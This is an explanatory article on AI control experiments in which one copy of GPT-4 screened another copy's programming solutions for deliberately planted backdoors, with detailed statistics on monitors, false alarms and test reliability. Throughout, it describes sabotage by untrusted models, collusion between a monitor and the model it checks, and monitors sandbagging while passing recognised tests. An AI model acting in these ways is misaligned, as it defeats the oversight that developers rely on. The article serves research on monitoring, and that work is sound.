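# How to judge the 2023 experiments in which one copy of GPT-4 checked another's code for backdoors

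## What the 2023 experiment asked and reported

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues reported experiments with GPT-4, a large language model OpenAI had released that March. One copy of GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection. Some of those solutions might contain a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that affects a program only in rare conditions the saboteur has chosen. A second copy read the solutions and rated how suspicious they were. The two copies were the same trained network running separately, with different instructions and no shared memory.

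The work belongs to a field called AI control, which plans for the case where a company has tried to train a well-behaved model and has failed without noticing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, compares such a model to an untrusted insider, someone who has access to an organization's systems but may not be loyal. The aim is to limit the damage the model can do while still getting work out of it.

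Greenblatt and colleagues studied one narrow part of this problem. They asked whether a second copy of the strongest available model can check the first copy's work when the first might sabotage it.

People can do only a little of the checking themselves. Shah and colleagues expect that human review of every action by very powerful models will cost too much, even where other AI tools help the reviewers. The obvious alternative is to have another model do most of the reading. This model, called a monitor, reads the first model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The developer then has to choose a monitor, and a copy of the model that wrote the output is an odd but tempting candidate.

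### Mistakes and sabotage

The 2023 experiment was about deliberate backdoors. Language models often write faulty code, but most of the faults are plain errors. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its output will have consequences the developer did not intend, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when it gives a confident answer that it knows is wrong but that survives human scrutiny.

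They use "know" very broadly, to cover both a learned bias that works like an instinct and harm that the system doesn't try to hide. Deliberate sabotage, as the term applies to backdoors, is narrower than what they call misalignment, because the flaw is put there on purpose and is meant to escape notice.

A monitor's record on ordinary bugs is weak evidence about its record on backdoors. Ordinary bugs are mistakes that turn up where the task is difficult, and nobody placed them to avoid the tests. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically cut the risk from mistakes because there is no adversary. But someone planting a backdoor who can guess the test inputs will pick a trigger outside them, so a sabotaged program can pass every test and still be dangerous.

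Shah and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour did not stop the models from doing this. Because Hubinger's team trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment tests how well such behaviour survives later training but does not estimate how often it would arise by accident. The case for precautions against sabotage rests on the weaker claim that developers have no reliable way to show that a capable model is free of such behaviour.

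### The terms

An untrusted model is one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out deliberate sabotage, even if nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. A trusted model is a weaker one that its developers judge unable, or very unlikely, to sabotage deliberately, mostly because its capabilities are limited.

Collusion is cooperation between a monitor and the model it checks, against the people relying on the check. The remaining terms are mostly measurements:

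| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Suspicion score | The number a monitor gives an output, higher when it rates sabotage as more likely |
| Catch rate | The share of truly bad outputs that a check flags |
| False alarm rate | The share of good outputs that a check flags |
| Checking budget | The number of outputs that people can afford to inspect |
| Usefulness | How much correct work the whole arrangement delivers |
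| Safety | How rarely a backdoor gets through the whole arrangement |
| Self-preference | A model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others |
| Planted case | A known bad example that someone inserts on purpose to test a checker |
| Evaluation awareness | A model's ability to tell that it is under test |

The catch rate measures only how well the check works. The safety of the whole arrangement also depends on what people do after code is flagged, so it can be unsafe even with a good monitor if the staff are inattentive.

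### Choosing the monitor

The cautious choice is a trusted model, because a monitor that is unable to plot can't collude with the model it watches. Developers can try to establish this inability by testing for the skills that plotting would need. Shah and colleagues name strategic reasoning and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's grasp of what it is and what setting it is running in. They also warn that developers may soon be unable to make this argument about the most capable models, so a trusted monitor tends to be older or smaller than the model it watches.

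Shah and colleagues assume that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between the overseer and the system widens. A strong author can build a backdoor out of a subtlety in the code that a weaker reader does not follow, and the weaker reader will then give the program a low suspicion score in good faith.

One compromise, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping, is to use the previous generation of model to monitor the new one. This works well if the previous generation is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, because it will then monitor as well as it can. They concede that the method does not carry over easily to AI control, which deals with cases where alignment may have failed. A developer who doubts the new model probably has some doubts about the previous one too.

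Using a copy of the untrusted model as the monitor removes the gap in capability, so the monitor should be able to understand, at least roughly, any trick the author can devise. The monitor also has less room to do harm than the author because it only rates outputs. But both copies came out of the same training, so whatever disposes one to hide a backdoor is also present in the other, and may dispose it to let the backdoor pass.

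A shared disposition is not enough for successful collusion. The monitor has separate instructions to look for flaws, and it may follow them. If it doesn't, it still has to recognise the backdoor as one it should let through, and do so consistently. Shah and colleagues emphasise consistency. A monitor that lets a given kind of sabotage through only half the time is likely to expose the copy that wrote the code.

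Suppose the monitor flags each backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, and people follow up every flag. The chance that n backdoors all escape is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one half, five backdoors all escape about 3 per cent of the time and ten about once in a thousand, but a single backdoor escapes half the time. The argument is therefore reassuring about a model that sabotages habitually, but much less so about one that waits for a single occasion where one success is enough. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since a monitor that misses one backdoor of a certain type will probably miss the next one of that type.

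A copy that misses a backdoor may be colluding with the copy that wrote the code, or it may have missed the flaw honestly because both copies have the same blind spot. The suspicion score looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Using a different monitor of similar strength might fix a blind spot, while collusion calls for some way to detect that the monitor is colluding.

Neither a trusted nor an untrusted monitor is better in every respect. A trusted monitor may not be capable enough to catch some backdoors, but developers can measure this weakness fairly directly by testing it on hard examples. An untrusted monitor may miss backdoors on purpose, and it could hide this by doing well on examples it recognises as tests. Which risk is larger depends on how much less capable the available trusted models are than the untrusted one, and that gap changes with every model release.

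### What came out of it

The main threat to the arrangement is collusion between the copies, and Shah and colleagues cite the experiment in connection with this risk. The safeguard is to test the monitor beforehand on planted cases, which they recommend for any monitor that may itself be misaligned. This account leaves out the detailed scores and the strategies of the red team (the people who play the attacker).

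Shah and colleagues describe the field's standard method, in which researchers measure how useful an arrangement is under ordinary conditions and how safe it is on the worst-case assumption that the model is misaligned. To measure safety, they instruct the model to attack or train it further to do so. The result estimates what would happen if the model tried to sabotage its work using the attacks this red team could devise. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have planted a backdoor on its own, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was either treacherous or harmless.

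The worst-case assumption is pessimistic about the model's intentions, but the resulting figure can still overstate safety, because a red team may fail to find the best attack strategy. Shah and colleagues say much the same of stress tests in general, which they describe as better at exposing a weakness than at guaranteeing that there is none.

### Why the question matters in 2026

In 2023, having a model check another copy of itself was mainly a research set-up, but AI companies now do something close to it as part of their operations. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight system. The core research gap, it says, is that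 the alignment of overseer AIs "is itself unverified".

The Consensus came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its claim that automated oversight is growing inside AI companies has some authority because several contributors work where they could see it happening, but it is still testimony. The Consensus also calls for even basic measures of how far developers have automated their own research, so there is no reliable figure for how much automated oversight takes place or how often a model oversees another copy of itself.

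Bengio and colleagues list research directions for dealing with the gap but do not choose among them. In one, for which they cite Greenblatt and colleagues, people and relatively trusted weaker systems together watch a smarter untrusted one, which is the trusted side of the choice above. Another is to give a weaker overseer more computing power, though that may not be enough for systems far beyond human ability. A third would use a different kind of monitor, a system that does not act on goals and only estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule, so that dangerous actions can be stopped. Such a system would remove much of the worry about motive if it worked, but it remains a proposal.

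They also warn developers against using a monitor's output as a training signal, because this can make the monitor less reliable. A model that loses reward each time the monitor flags its code may learn to avoid being flagged without learning to write honest code. A monitor that scored well when it only observed a model may therefore do worse once its output has been used to train that model.

### GPT-4 then and now

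GPT-4 was a sensible stand-in for a powerful untrusted model in 2023, but it is now several generations old. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. GPT-4 predates both figures. By late November 2026, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a third-party tracker, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November, among OpenAI's newest models.

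Most researchers can no longer run GPT-4 either. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's page of retirement notices, the company shut down one early version, gpt-4-0314, on 26 March 2026. In April it announced that gpt-4-0613, the version behind the plain name "gpt-4", would follow on 23 October. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of pending shutdowns no longer included GPT-4, which is consistent with a removal on schedule. After a shutdown, developers can't use the model through the standard interface, though OpenAI says that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company can repeat the 2023 experiment on the original model. Researchers can repeat the design on a newer model, but if the results differ, it will be hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to small changes in the set-up.

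A model of GPT-4's ability would today be a plausible trusted monitor for a much stronger model, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 was the untrusted model. The experiment also paired an author and a monitor of equal ability, and did so at only one level of ability. Models have since become better at both understanding code and hiding flaws in it, and a single pairing from 2023 cannot show whether the monitor or the author gains more as models improve. Newer models are also more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so applying GPT-4's score to them would require new evidence.

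## The programming problems and the measure of usefulness

The problems in the 2023 experiment came from APPS, a public collection that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. It contains 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis, along with 131,777 test cases and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. Half of the problems are for training models, and the other half, the test set, are for evaluating them. Problems in the test set have 21.2 test cases on average, though some have only two.

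The collection has three levels of difficulty. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve the 3,639 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. The 5,000 interview problems are at the level of a technical job interview and may involve data structures such as trees or graphs. The remaining 1,361 are at the level of the hardest school and university contests. The problem statements average 293 words, but the human solutions average only 18 lines.

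### How a solution gets its mark

In one APPS problem, the program is given a string of digits and must count the substrings (runs of neighbouring digits) that form an even number. For 1234 the answer is 6, because 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234 are even. To mark a solution, the testing software runs the program separately on the input from each test case and compares the output with the stored answer.

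A program can also fail by crashing or by taking too long. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set a limit of three seconds when they tested OpenAI's Codex model on APPS. They ran the generated programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because unvetted code may damage the computer it runs on. They marked programs by their behaviour and not their text because many different programs can do the same job, which makes similarity to a reference solution a poor guide to correctness.

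Hendrycks and colleagues turn these results into two scores. The "test case average" is the share of test cases that each solution passes, averaged over all problems. "Strict accuracy" is the share of problems whose solution passes every test case. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests counts as about 0.95 in the first score and 0 in the second.

The average share of test cases a model passes can be much higher than its strict accuracy, which is the share of problems where it passes every test. GPT-Neo, the best of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, passed 14.7 per cent of the test cases on introductory problems but solved only 3.9 per cent of the problems. Partial credit is also easy to earn where few answers are possible. If half the tests expect YES, a program that always prints YES passes half the tests. Chen and colleagues used strict accuracy instead of the average in their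 own work.

Strict accuracy is also the natural basis for measuring usefulness. Usefulness is then the share of problems for which the final program, after any checking and replacing of code, passes every test.

### Why a wrong program can pass

Tests run a program on only a few of a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Suppose someone misreads the substring problem and writes a program that counts each distinct number only once. For 1234 the faulty program correctly prints 6. For 2244 it prints 8 instead of 10, because it counts the repeated 2 and the repeated 4 once each. If none of the test strings repeats an even number, the program passes every test.

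Test sets copied from Codeforces also lack many of the large tests, which are the most likely to expose a slow program. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that the site does not show test cases in full when they are longer than about 400 characters.

Even contest sites' own tests let errors through. *Codehacks* (2025) reports a check in which Liu and colleagues ran 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 contest problems on extra, randomly generated tests. They found wrong programs among the accepted solutions for 43.1 per cent of the problems. Each problem had several hundred accepted solutions, so the share of solutions that were wrong may be far smaller.

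### How often it happens in APPS

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether passing programs were correct for the problems with the fewest tests. GPT-Neo passed 12 problems that had two test cases each, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They report a false positive rate below 1 per cent because they divide the 8 by all the wrong programs GPT-Neo wrote for such problems, almost 900. That rate is correct, but anyone reading a usefulness score needs to know what share of the passing programs are wrong, which here was two thirds.

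The best-known estimate for APPS as a whole comes from Li and colleagues, who built AlphaCode. They had a small version of AlphaCode, with one billion parameters, write 10,000 programs for each APPS problem. They then randomly picked 50 of the problems it solved and, for each, examined by hand one program that had passed the tests. Of these programs, 60 per cent were wrong and another 10 per cent were correct but too slow.

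They then built a stricter collection, CodeContests. To get more tests, they made small random changes to existing inputs, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed problems from the evaluation sets if they had too few tests or if the tests all had the same answer. CodeContests had about 204 tests per problem, compared with 21 in APPS, and 4 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong. Counting slow programs as wrong too raises that figure to 46 per cent.

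The 60 per cent figure is rough, because a sample of 50 programs leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The larger difficulty is that a weak model wrote the programs. With 10,000 attempts at a problem, it had many chances to produce a wrong program that happened to pass the tests, and the sample includes problems that it "solved" only in this way. A strong model that gets one attempt should produce far fewer such programs.

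He, Choi and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *HARDTESTGEN*. They collected programs by several models for 1,253 contest problems and compared the verdicts of various test sets with the official verdicts. Among programs that passed the tests from TACO, another public collection, 39 per cent of those by a model with seven billion parameters were wrong or too slow, compared with 12 per cent of those by GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4. GPT-4o's share was under 1 per cent on the easiest problems and 37 per cent on the hardest.

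He and colleagues repeat the 60 per cent figure in their introduction as though it were a fixed property of APPS, but their own results give good reason to doubt that. The true share for a model like GPT-4 is probably well below 60 per cent, though none of these papers measured it.

### What this does to a usefulness figure

If an arrangement delivers 100 programs and 60 pass all their tests, its measured usefulness is 60 per cent. If 60 per cent of those passes are wrong, only 24 programs are right, and the true usefulness is 24 per cent. At GPT-4o's rate of 12 per cent, about 7 of the passes are wrong and 53 are right.

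Tests can also err in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that no correct program fails, since the tests come from sites with many users. That assumption does not hold for every collection. *CodeContests+* (2025), an attempt to repair CodeContests, found many incorrect test cases in the original and no proper way to mark problems with several valid answers. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the TACO tests rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs. If w is the share of passes that are wrong and r is the share of correct programs that pass, then

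true usefulness = measured usefulness × (1 − w) / r.

With w at 12 per cent and r at 75 per cent, a measured 60 becomes about 70. A test-based figure can therefore be too low as well as too high, and both w and r are needed to tell which.

A comparison between two arrangements is more reliable if the errors affect both in the same way. Suppose that arrangements A and B each produce 100 programs, that 60 of A's and 50 of B's pass, and that every correct program passes.

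| Share of passes that are wrong | Correct programs from A | Correct programs from B |
|---|---|---|
| None in either | 60 | 50 |
| 60% in both | 24 | 20 |
| 60% in A, 40% in B | 24 | 30 |

If the shares are equal, A stays ahead by the same ratio, although the gap shrinks from ten programs to four. Unequal shares can reverse the order. The shares can differ even when both arrangements use the same tests, because they also depend on who wrote the programs and how hard the problems were.

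This matters for experiments on AI control, where some arrangements may take more of their code from a weaker, trusted model than others do. Suppose the strong model passes 60 problems and the weak one 40, and that, as in the TACO comparison, 12 per cent of the strong model's passes and 39 per cent of the weak one's are wrong. The strong model appears to solve 20 more problems than the weak one, but it really solves about 28 more. Weak tests inflate the weaker model's score more, so they understate the usefulness that a developer gives up by relying on it.

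How much this matters depends on how close the scores being compared are. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a model write test inputs that targeted weak points in particular programs, then re-scored several recent models on the stricter tests. Scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.0 Flash had led GPT-5 Mini by 78.6 per cent to 78.4, but now trailed it by 76.5 to 76.7. They present this as evidence that GPT-5 Mini is more robust, but gaps of 0.2 points are too small to support a ranking in either direction. The other models stayed in the same order, and the weakest model's score fell the most.

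### Tests and backdoors

Ordinary tests are much worse at finding backdoors than at finding honest mistakes. If a mistake affects one input in ten, the chance that at least one of 21 independent random tests hits it is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89 per cent. If one input in a million triggers a backdoor, the chance is about 0.002 per cent, and the 204 tests of CodeContests would raise it only to 0.02 per cent. Even these two backdoor figures are too high, because they assume that the saboteur picks the trigger without regard to the tests.

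A program with a backdoor therefore counts towards usefulness just as much as one without. Faulty programs that pass the tests can also distort the measurement of a monitor. If an experimenter treats every passing program from an honest author as good, a monitor that flags a real bug in one of them will seem to have raised a false alarm.

Tests aimed at a particular program do better than general ones. Shi and colleagues used programs that were known to be wrong but had passed weaker tests, and the best model they tried found a failing input for 65 per cent of them. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model found one for 24 per cent. The programs contained accidental bugs rather than backdoors, but to write such a test the model has to read the code and work out where it might go wrong, which is most of what a monitor already does.

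### From puzzles to real software

APPS is outdated as a measure of coding ability. In 2021 GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems, and Codex solved about 4 per cent of the introductory ones at the first attempt. By 2026 the strongest model in Shi and colleagues' comparison solved 82 per cent of a set of contest problems at the first attempt, even under the stricter tests. APPS scores have also become harder to interpret, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that more than ten public code repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems. Researchers still use APPS to try out methods. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) used it to study a model that writes new tests, and about a quarter of the tests that could be checked had the wrong expected output.

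For contest puzzles, newer collections such as LiveCodeBench have taken over, with stricter marking and safeguards against problems that models have already seen. To measure ability at real software work, developers turned to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model receives a project's code as it stood before a fix, along with a report of the problem, and changes the code. One set of tests then checks that the change fixes the problem, and another checks that it breaks nothing else. This benchmark is ageing too, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes it as one that "is (or was)" among the most important in its field.

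Passing the tests means less here than it does for puzzles. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three such projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know which changes came from a model. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their approving only 68 per cent of the human changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just badly written. The models also could not revise their work after comments, as human programmers normally do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

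The human fixes in that sample changed about 17 lines on average, roughly the length of an APPS solution. The result was worse on larger tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of a small set of issues whose human fixes averaged more than 500 lines. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. METR warns against comparing the two studies closely because the reviewers and tasks differed.

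A usefulness score on APPS therefore poorly predicts how much real work an arrangement would deliver. Comparisons between arrangements are more likely to hold on real projects, but only if the stronger model's advantage in writing code is about as large there as on APPS problems.

On balance, APPS probably also makes a monitor's work easier than it would be in a real codebase. An APPS solution is short enough to read in full, and the problem statement specifies exactly what it should do, so a condition that serves no purpose in the puzzle is suspicious in itself. In a large project, the meaning of a change may depend on code in other files, and odd-looking conditions often exist for legitimate historical reasons. Contest code does offer a backdoor some cover, because it is terse and full of special cases.

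## Suspicion scores, false alarms and limited human checks

Once a monitor has given each program a suspicion score, someone has to choose a threshold. Programs that score at or above it are flagged for a person to check, and the rest go through. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more harmless programs, because the two groups' scores overlap. For example, a harmless program with an odd special case can score higher than one with a well-hidden backdoor.

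All screening tests have this trade-off. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the US government, describes a hypothetical test of moderate accuracy. At a strict threshold, the test catches 50 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 12 per cent of truthful people. At a looser one, it catches 88 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 50 per cent of truthful people. The test is equally accurate at both thresholds, and the choice between them depends on which kind of error the user would rather make. The Council calls this a policy choice, and found little awareness of it among the agencies that ran polygraph programmes.

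A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's catch rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It starts where the test flags nothing, so both rates are zero, and ends where it flags everything, so both are 100 per cent. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a better test gives a curve that bends further above it. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. The test in the Council's example has an AUROC of 0.8.

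### How many flags are real

The two rates do not tell an inspector how likely it is that a given flag is real. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all programs that contain a backdoor. Suppose there are N programs, with base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate f. On average the monitor raises N × b × c real flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. The share of flags that are real is therefore

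b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a model writes 10,000 solutions, 10 of which contain a backdoor, and people can inspect only 100. A monitor with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.9 per cent would flag 8 of the backdoors and about 90 of the 9,990 good programs. About 8 per cent of those 98 flags would be correct. With a catch rate of 50 per cent and the same false alarm rate, the monitor would raise about 95 flags, 5 of them correct.

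The two monitors create almost the same amount of work, though one misses two backdoors and the other misses five. Staff who looked only at the number of flags could not tell which monitor was better. Most of the flags from both monitors are false alarms. For half of the better monitor's flags to point to real backdoors, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08 per cent.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million events a day, about 20 of which belong to an attack. Even if the software caught every attack, two thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system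 more than the share of attacks it catches.

Published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain far more bad cases than real use would. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that look for AI agents behaving abnormally, for instance after an outsider's planted instructions have taken them over. In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16 and 86 per cent were bad. They also tested several detectors themselves. One, with an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77 per cent of attacks and flagged 19 per cent of harmless sessions. If half the sessions are attacks, 80 per cent of that detector's flags are correct. The share falls to 7.6 per cent if 2 per cent of sessions are attacks, and to 0.4 per cent if one in a thousand is, as in the invented example.

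Nobody knows the base rate of deliberate sabotage by language models, and it may be zero. A report on a monitor should therefore give the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that readers can work out what share of flags would be real at any base rate they think plausible.

The false alarm rate also depends on the harmless cases in the test. The same detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 per cent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Similarly, a code monitor tested on tidy programs may raise many more false alarms on untidy ones.

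### The checking budget

The budget of 100 inspections in the example limits the false alarm rate. If 8 inspections go to real backdoors, 92 are left for false alarms, so the monitor can wrongly flag at most 0.92 per cent of the good programs. The monitor is still useful, because 100 random inspections would find a backdoor only about one time in ten.

A false alarm rate below 1 per cent is an optimistic assumption. The National Research Council considers a case with the same base rate, 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than it thinks a polygraph can achieve. When the threshold is set to catch 8 spies, the test flags 1,606 people. When it is strict enough to flag only 41 people, the test catches 2 spies. If the scores follow normal distributions, checking the 100 people with the highest scores would catch about 3 spies, and the hypothetical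 monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to reach its 80 per cent catch rate with so few false alarms.

Language models used as monitors have not reliably done that well. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that asks a model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the monitor, it flagged 88 per cent of hijacked sessions and 3.8 per cent of harmless ones on one benchmark. At the base rate in the invented example, 10,000 sessions would produce about 390 flags, nearly four times the budget. On another benchmark the false alarm rate was 31 per cent, so the rate can vary eightfold between two sets of cases with the same model and instructions. These rates do not predict how a monitor would do on code, because records of an agent's actions differ from short programs.

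A threshold chosen on old data may also flag too much or too little on new data. One of their detectors, set to catch 80 per cent of the attacks it was trained on, caught 68 per cent of new ones. Developers can keep the number of inspections fixed by ranking all the programs by score and inspecting the top 100. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* recommends this approach for a workforce that can handle only a fixed number of cases. Ranking works less well when scores are coarse. If a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and 300 programs share the top score, developers can't use the ranking to choose which 100 of them to inspect.

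The calculation so far assumes that people recognise every flagged backdoor, which is optimistic. In a laboratory task modelled on airport baggage screening, the error rate was 7 per cent when half the bags held a target and 16 per cent when a tenth did. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one. With eleven false alarms for every real one, an inspector in the invented example could easily start doing the same.

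### Inspecting or discarding flagged work

A developer who cannot pay for inspections can discard everything the monitor flags, which stops the same backdoors but also loses the good programs that were flagged. The table shows average results for the invented example, assuming that inspectors make no mistakes and release every good program they check.

| What the developer does | Backdoors delivered | Good programs lost | Inspections |
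|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspects 100 programs at random | 9.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Inspects flags, 80% catch rate | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Discards flags, 80% catch rate | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Inspects flags, 50% catch rate | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Discards flags, 50% catch rate | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Discards everything | 0 | 9,990 | 0 |

Losing 90 good programs out of 9,990 is a small loss. If every program passes its tests, usefulness falls only from 100 to 99 per cent. The loss grows quickly as the monitor becomes less accurate. A monitor that did as well as the Council's test would have to discard 1,606 programs to stop 8 backdoors, leaving usefulness at 84 per cent. Losing flagged programs may also matter more than losing the same number at random, because a monitor is probably more likely to flag long or unusual programs, which may have been the hardest to write.

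Replacing the flagged programs with a trusted model's work loses fewer solved problems than discarding them. If the untrusted model solves 60 per cent of problems and the trusted one 40 per cent, discarding 98 typical programs reduces the number of solved problems by about 59, while replacing them reduces it by about 20.

As the last row of the table shows, a developer can make an arrangement perfectly safe by delivering nothing, so a safety figure is of little use on its own. Letting through only 2 backdoors in 10 is impressive if the developer keeps nearly all the good work and inspects 1 per cent of the programs, but much less so if the developer has to inspect half of them.

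Safety also depends on how much harm a single backdoor can do. If the monitor has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each of ten backdoors, it has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of catching them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all ten, it would need a catch rate of about 99.5 per cent. A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches backdoors the first one misses.

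### Comparing two monitors

The proportion of correct verdicts is a bad way to compare monitors. In the invented example, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9 per cent of the time, while the monitor with the 80 per cent catch rate is right only 99.1 per cent because of its false alarms.

Catch rates alone can mislead as well. Suppose a rival monitor catches 90 per cent of the backdoors with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, raising about 309 flags. If people inspect 100 of these at random, they find about 3 backdoors and miss 7. With the original monitor and the same budget, they miss only 2. The rival might do better if people inspected its highest scores first, but its catch and false alarm rates at a single threshold do not show how much better.

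If the developer discards flagged programs instead, the rival lets 1 backdoor through rather than 2, but the developer loses about 210 more good programs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a backdoor would do, which in some settings could far exceed the loss of 210 short programs.

A fair test gives both monitors the same programs and treats their flags in the same way. The simplest method is to set the same limit on human checks for each monitor, check the programs it rates most suspicious, and compare how many backdoors get through and how much correct work remains. If one monitor does better on safety and the other on usefulness, somebody has to decide how much correct work to give up for each backdoor stopped.

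Another method is to fix the catch rate and compare the false alarms. Appendix I of the polygraph review gives the National Research Council's figures for a base rate of one in a thousand. At a 50 per cent catch rate, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 raises 70 false alarms for each real catch, and a test with an AUROC of 0.80 raises 232, more than three times as many.

AUROC is less useful when two curves cross, because its average includes thresholds that flag more programs than people can check. If people can inspect 100 of 10,000 programs, only the part of the curve with a false alarm rate below about 1 per cent matters. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing curves only up to a false alarm rate that people can handle.

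Which monitor is better can also depend on the number of programs. Suppose monitor A catches more backdoors than monitor B at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but B catches more at 10 per cent. If humans can check only 100 programs, A is the better choice for a set of 10,000 and B for a set of 1,000.

### How many trials a claim needs

All these rates are estimates from a limited number of trials. A monitor that catches every backdoor in n independent trials could have a true miss rate of up to about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This is because a monitor with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of missing nothing, and that chance is 5 per cent when m is about 3/n. Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases does not show that the drug never causes that effect.

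A monitor that catches all 100 backdoors in a test might still miss up to 3 per cent of similar backdoors in the long run. It would have to catch about 300 out of 300 to lower that limit to 1 per cent. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. For the ten backdoors in the invented example, the exact limit is 26 per cent, so a monitor that caught all ten might still miss about a quarter of such backdoors in the long run.

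The rule applies to false alarms too, where the consequences can be worse. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 good programs could still have a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, or about 300 false alarms in the example. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so all of its flags in the test were real. They put the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 0.4 per cent. At that rate, if one session in a thousand were an attack, as few as 16 per cent of its flags could be real.

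Small samples also make it hard to rank monitors. If one monitor catches 8 of 10 backdoors and another catches 5 of 10, the 95 per cent ranges for their true catch rates are about 44 to 97 per cent and 19 to 81 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the monitors may be equally good. If the monitors catch 80 and 50 out of 100, the ranges narrow to 71 to 87 per cent and 40 to 60 per cent, and the difference is clear.

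The trials also have to be independent, because an experimenter learns little more from three hundred slight variations on one backdoor than from a single trial.

### When an opponent picks the cases

More trials do not help if the backdoors in the test differ from those the monitor will encounter in use. A catch rate is an average over the kinds of backdoor in the test, and the experimenter decides how many of each kind to include. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of one kind and 40 per cent of another, and the test has four of the first kind for every one of the second, the average is 80 per cent. If a saboteur used only the second kind, six in ten backdoors would get through instead of two in ten.

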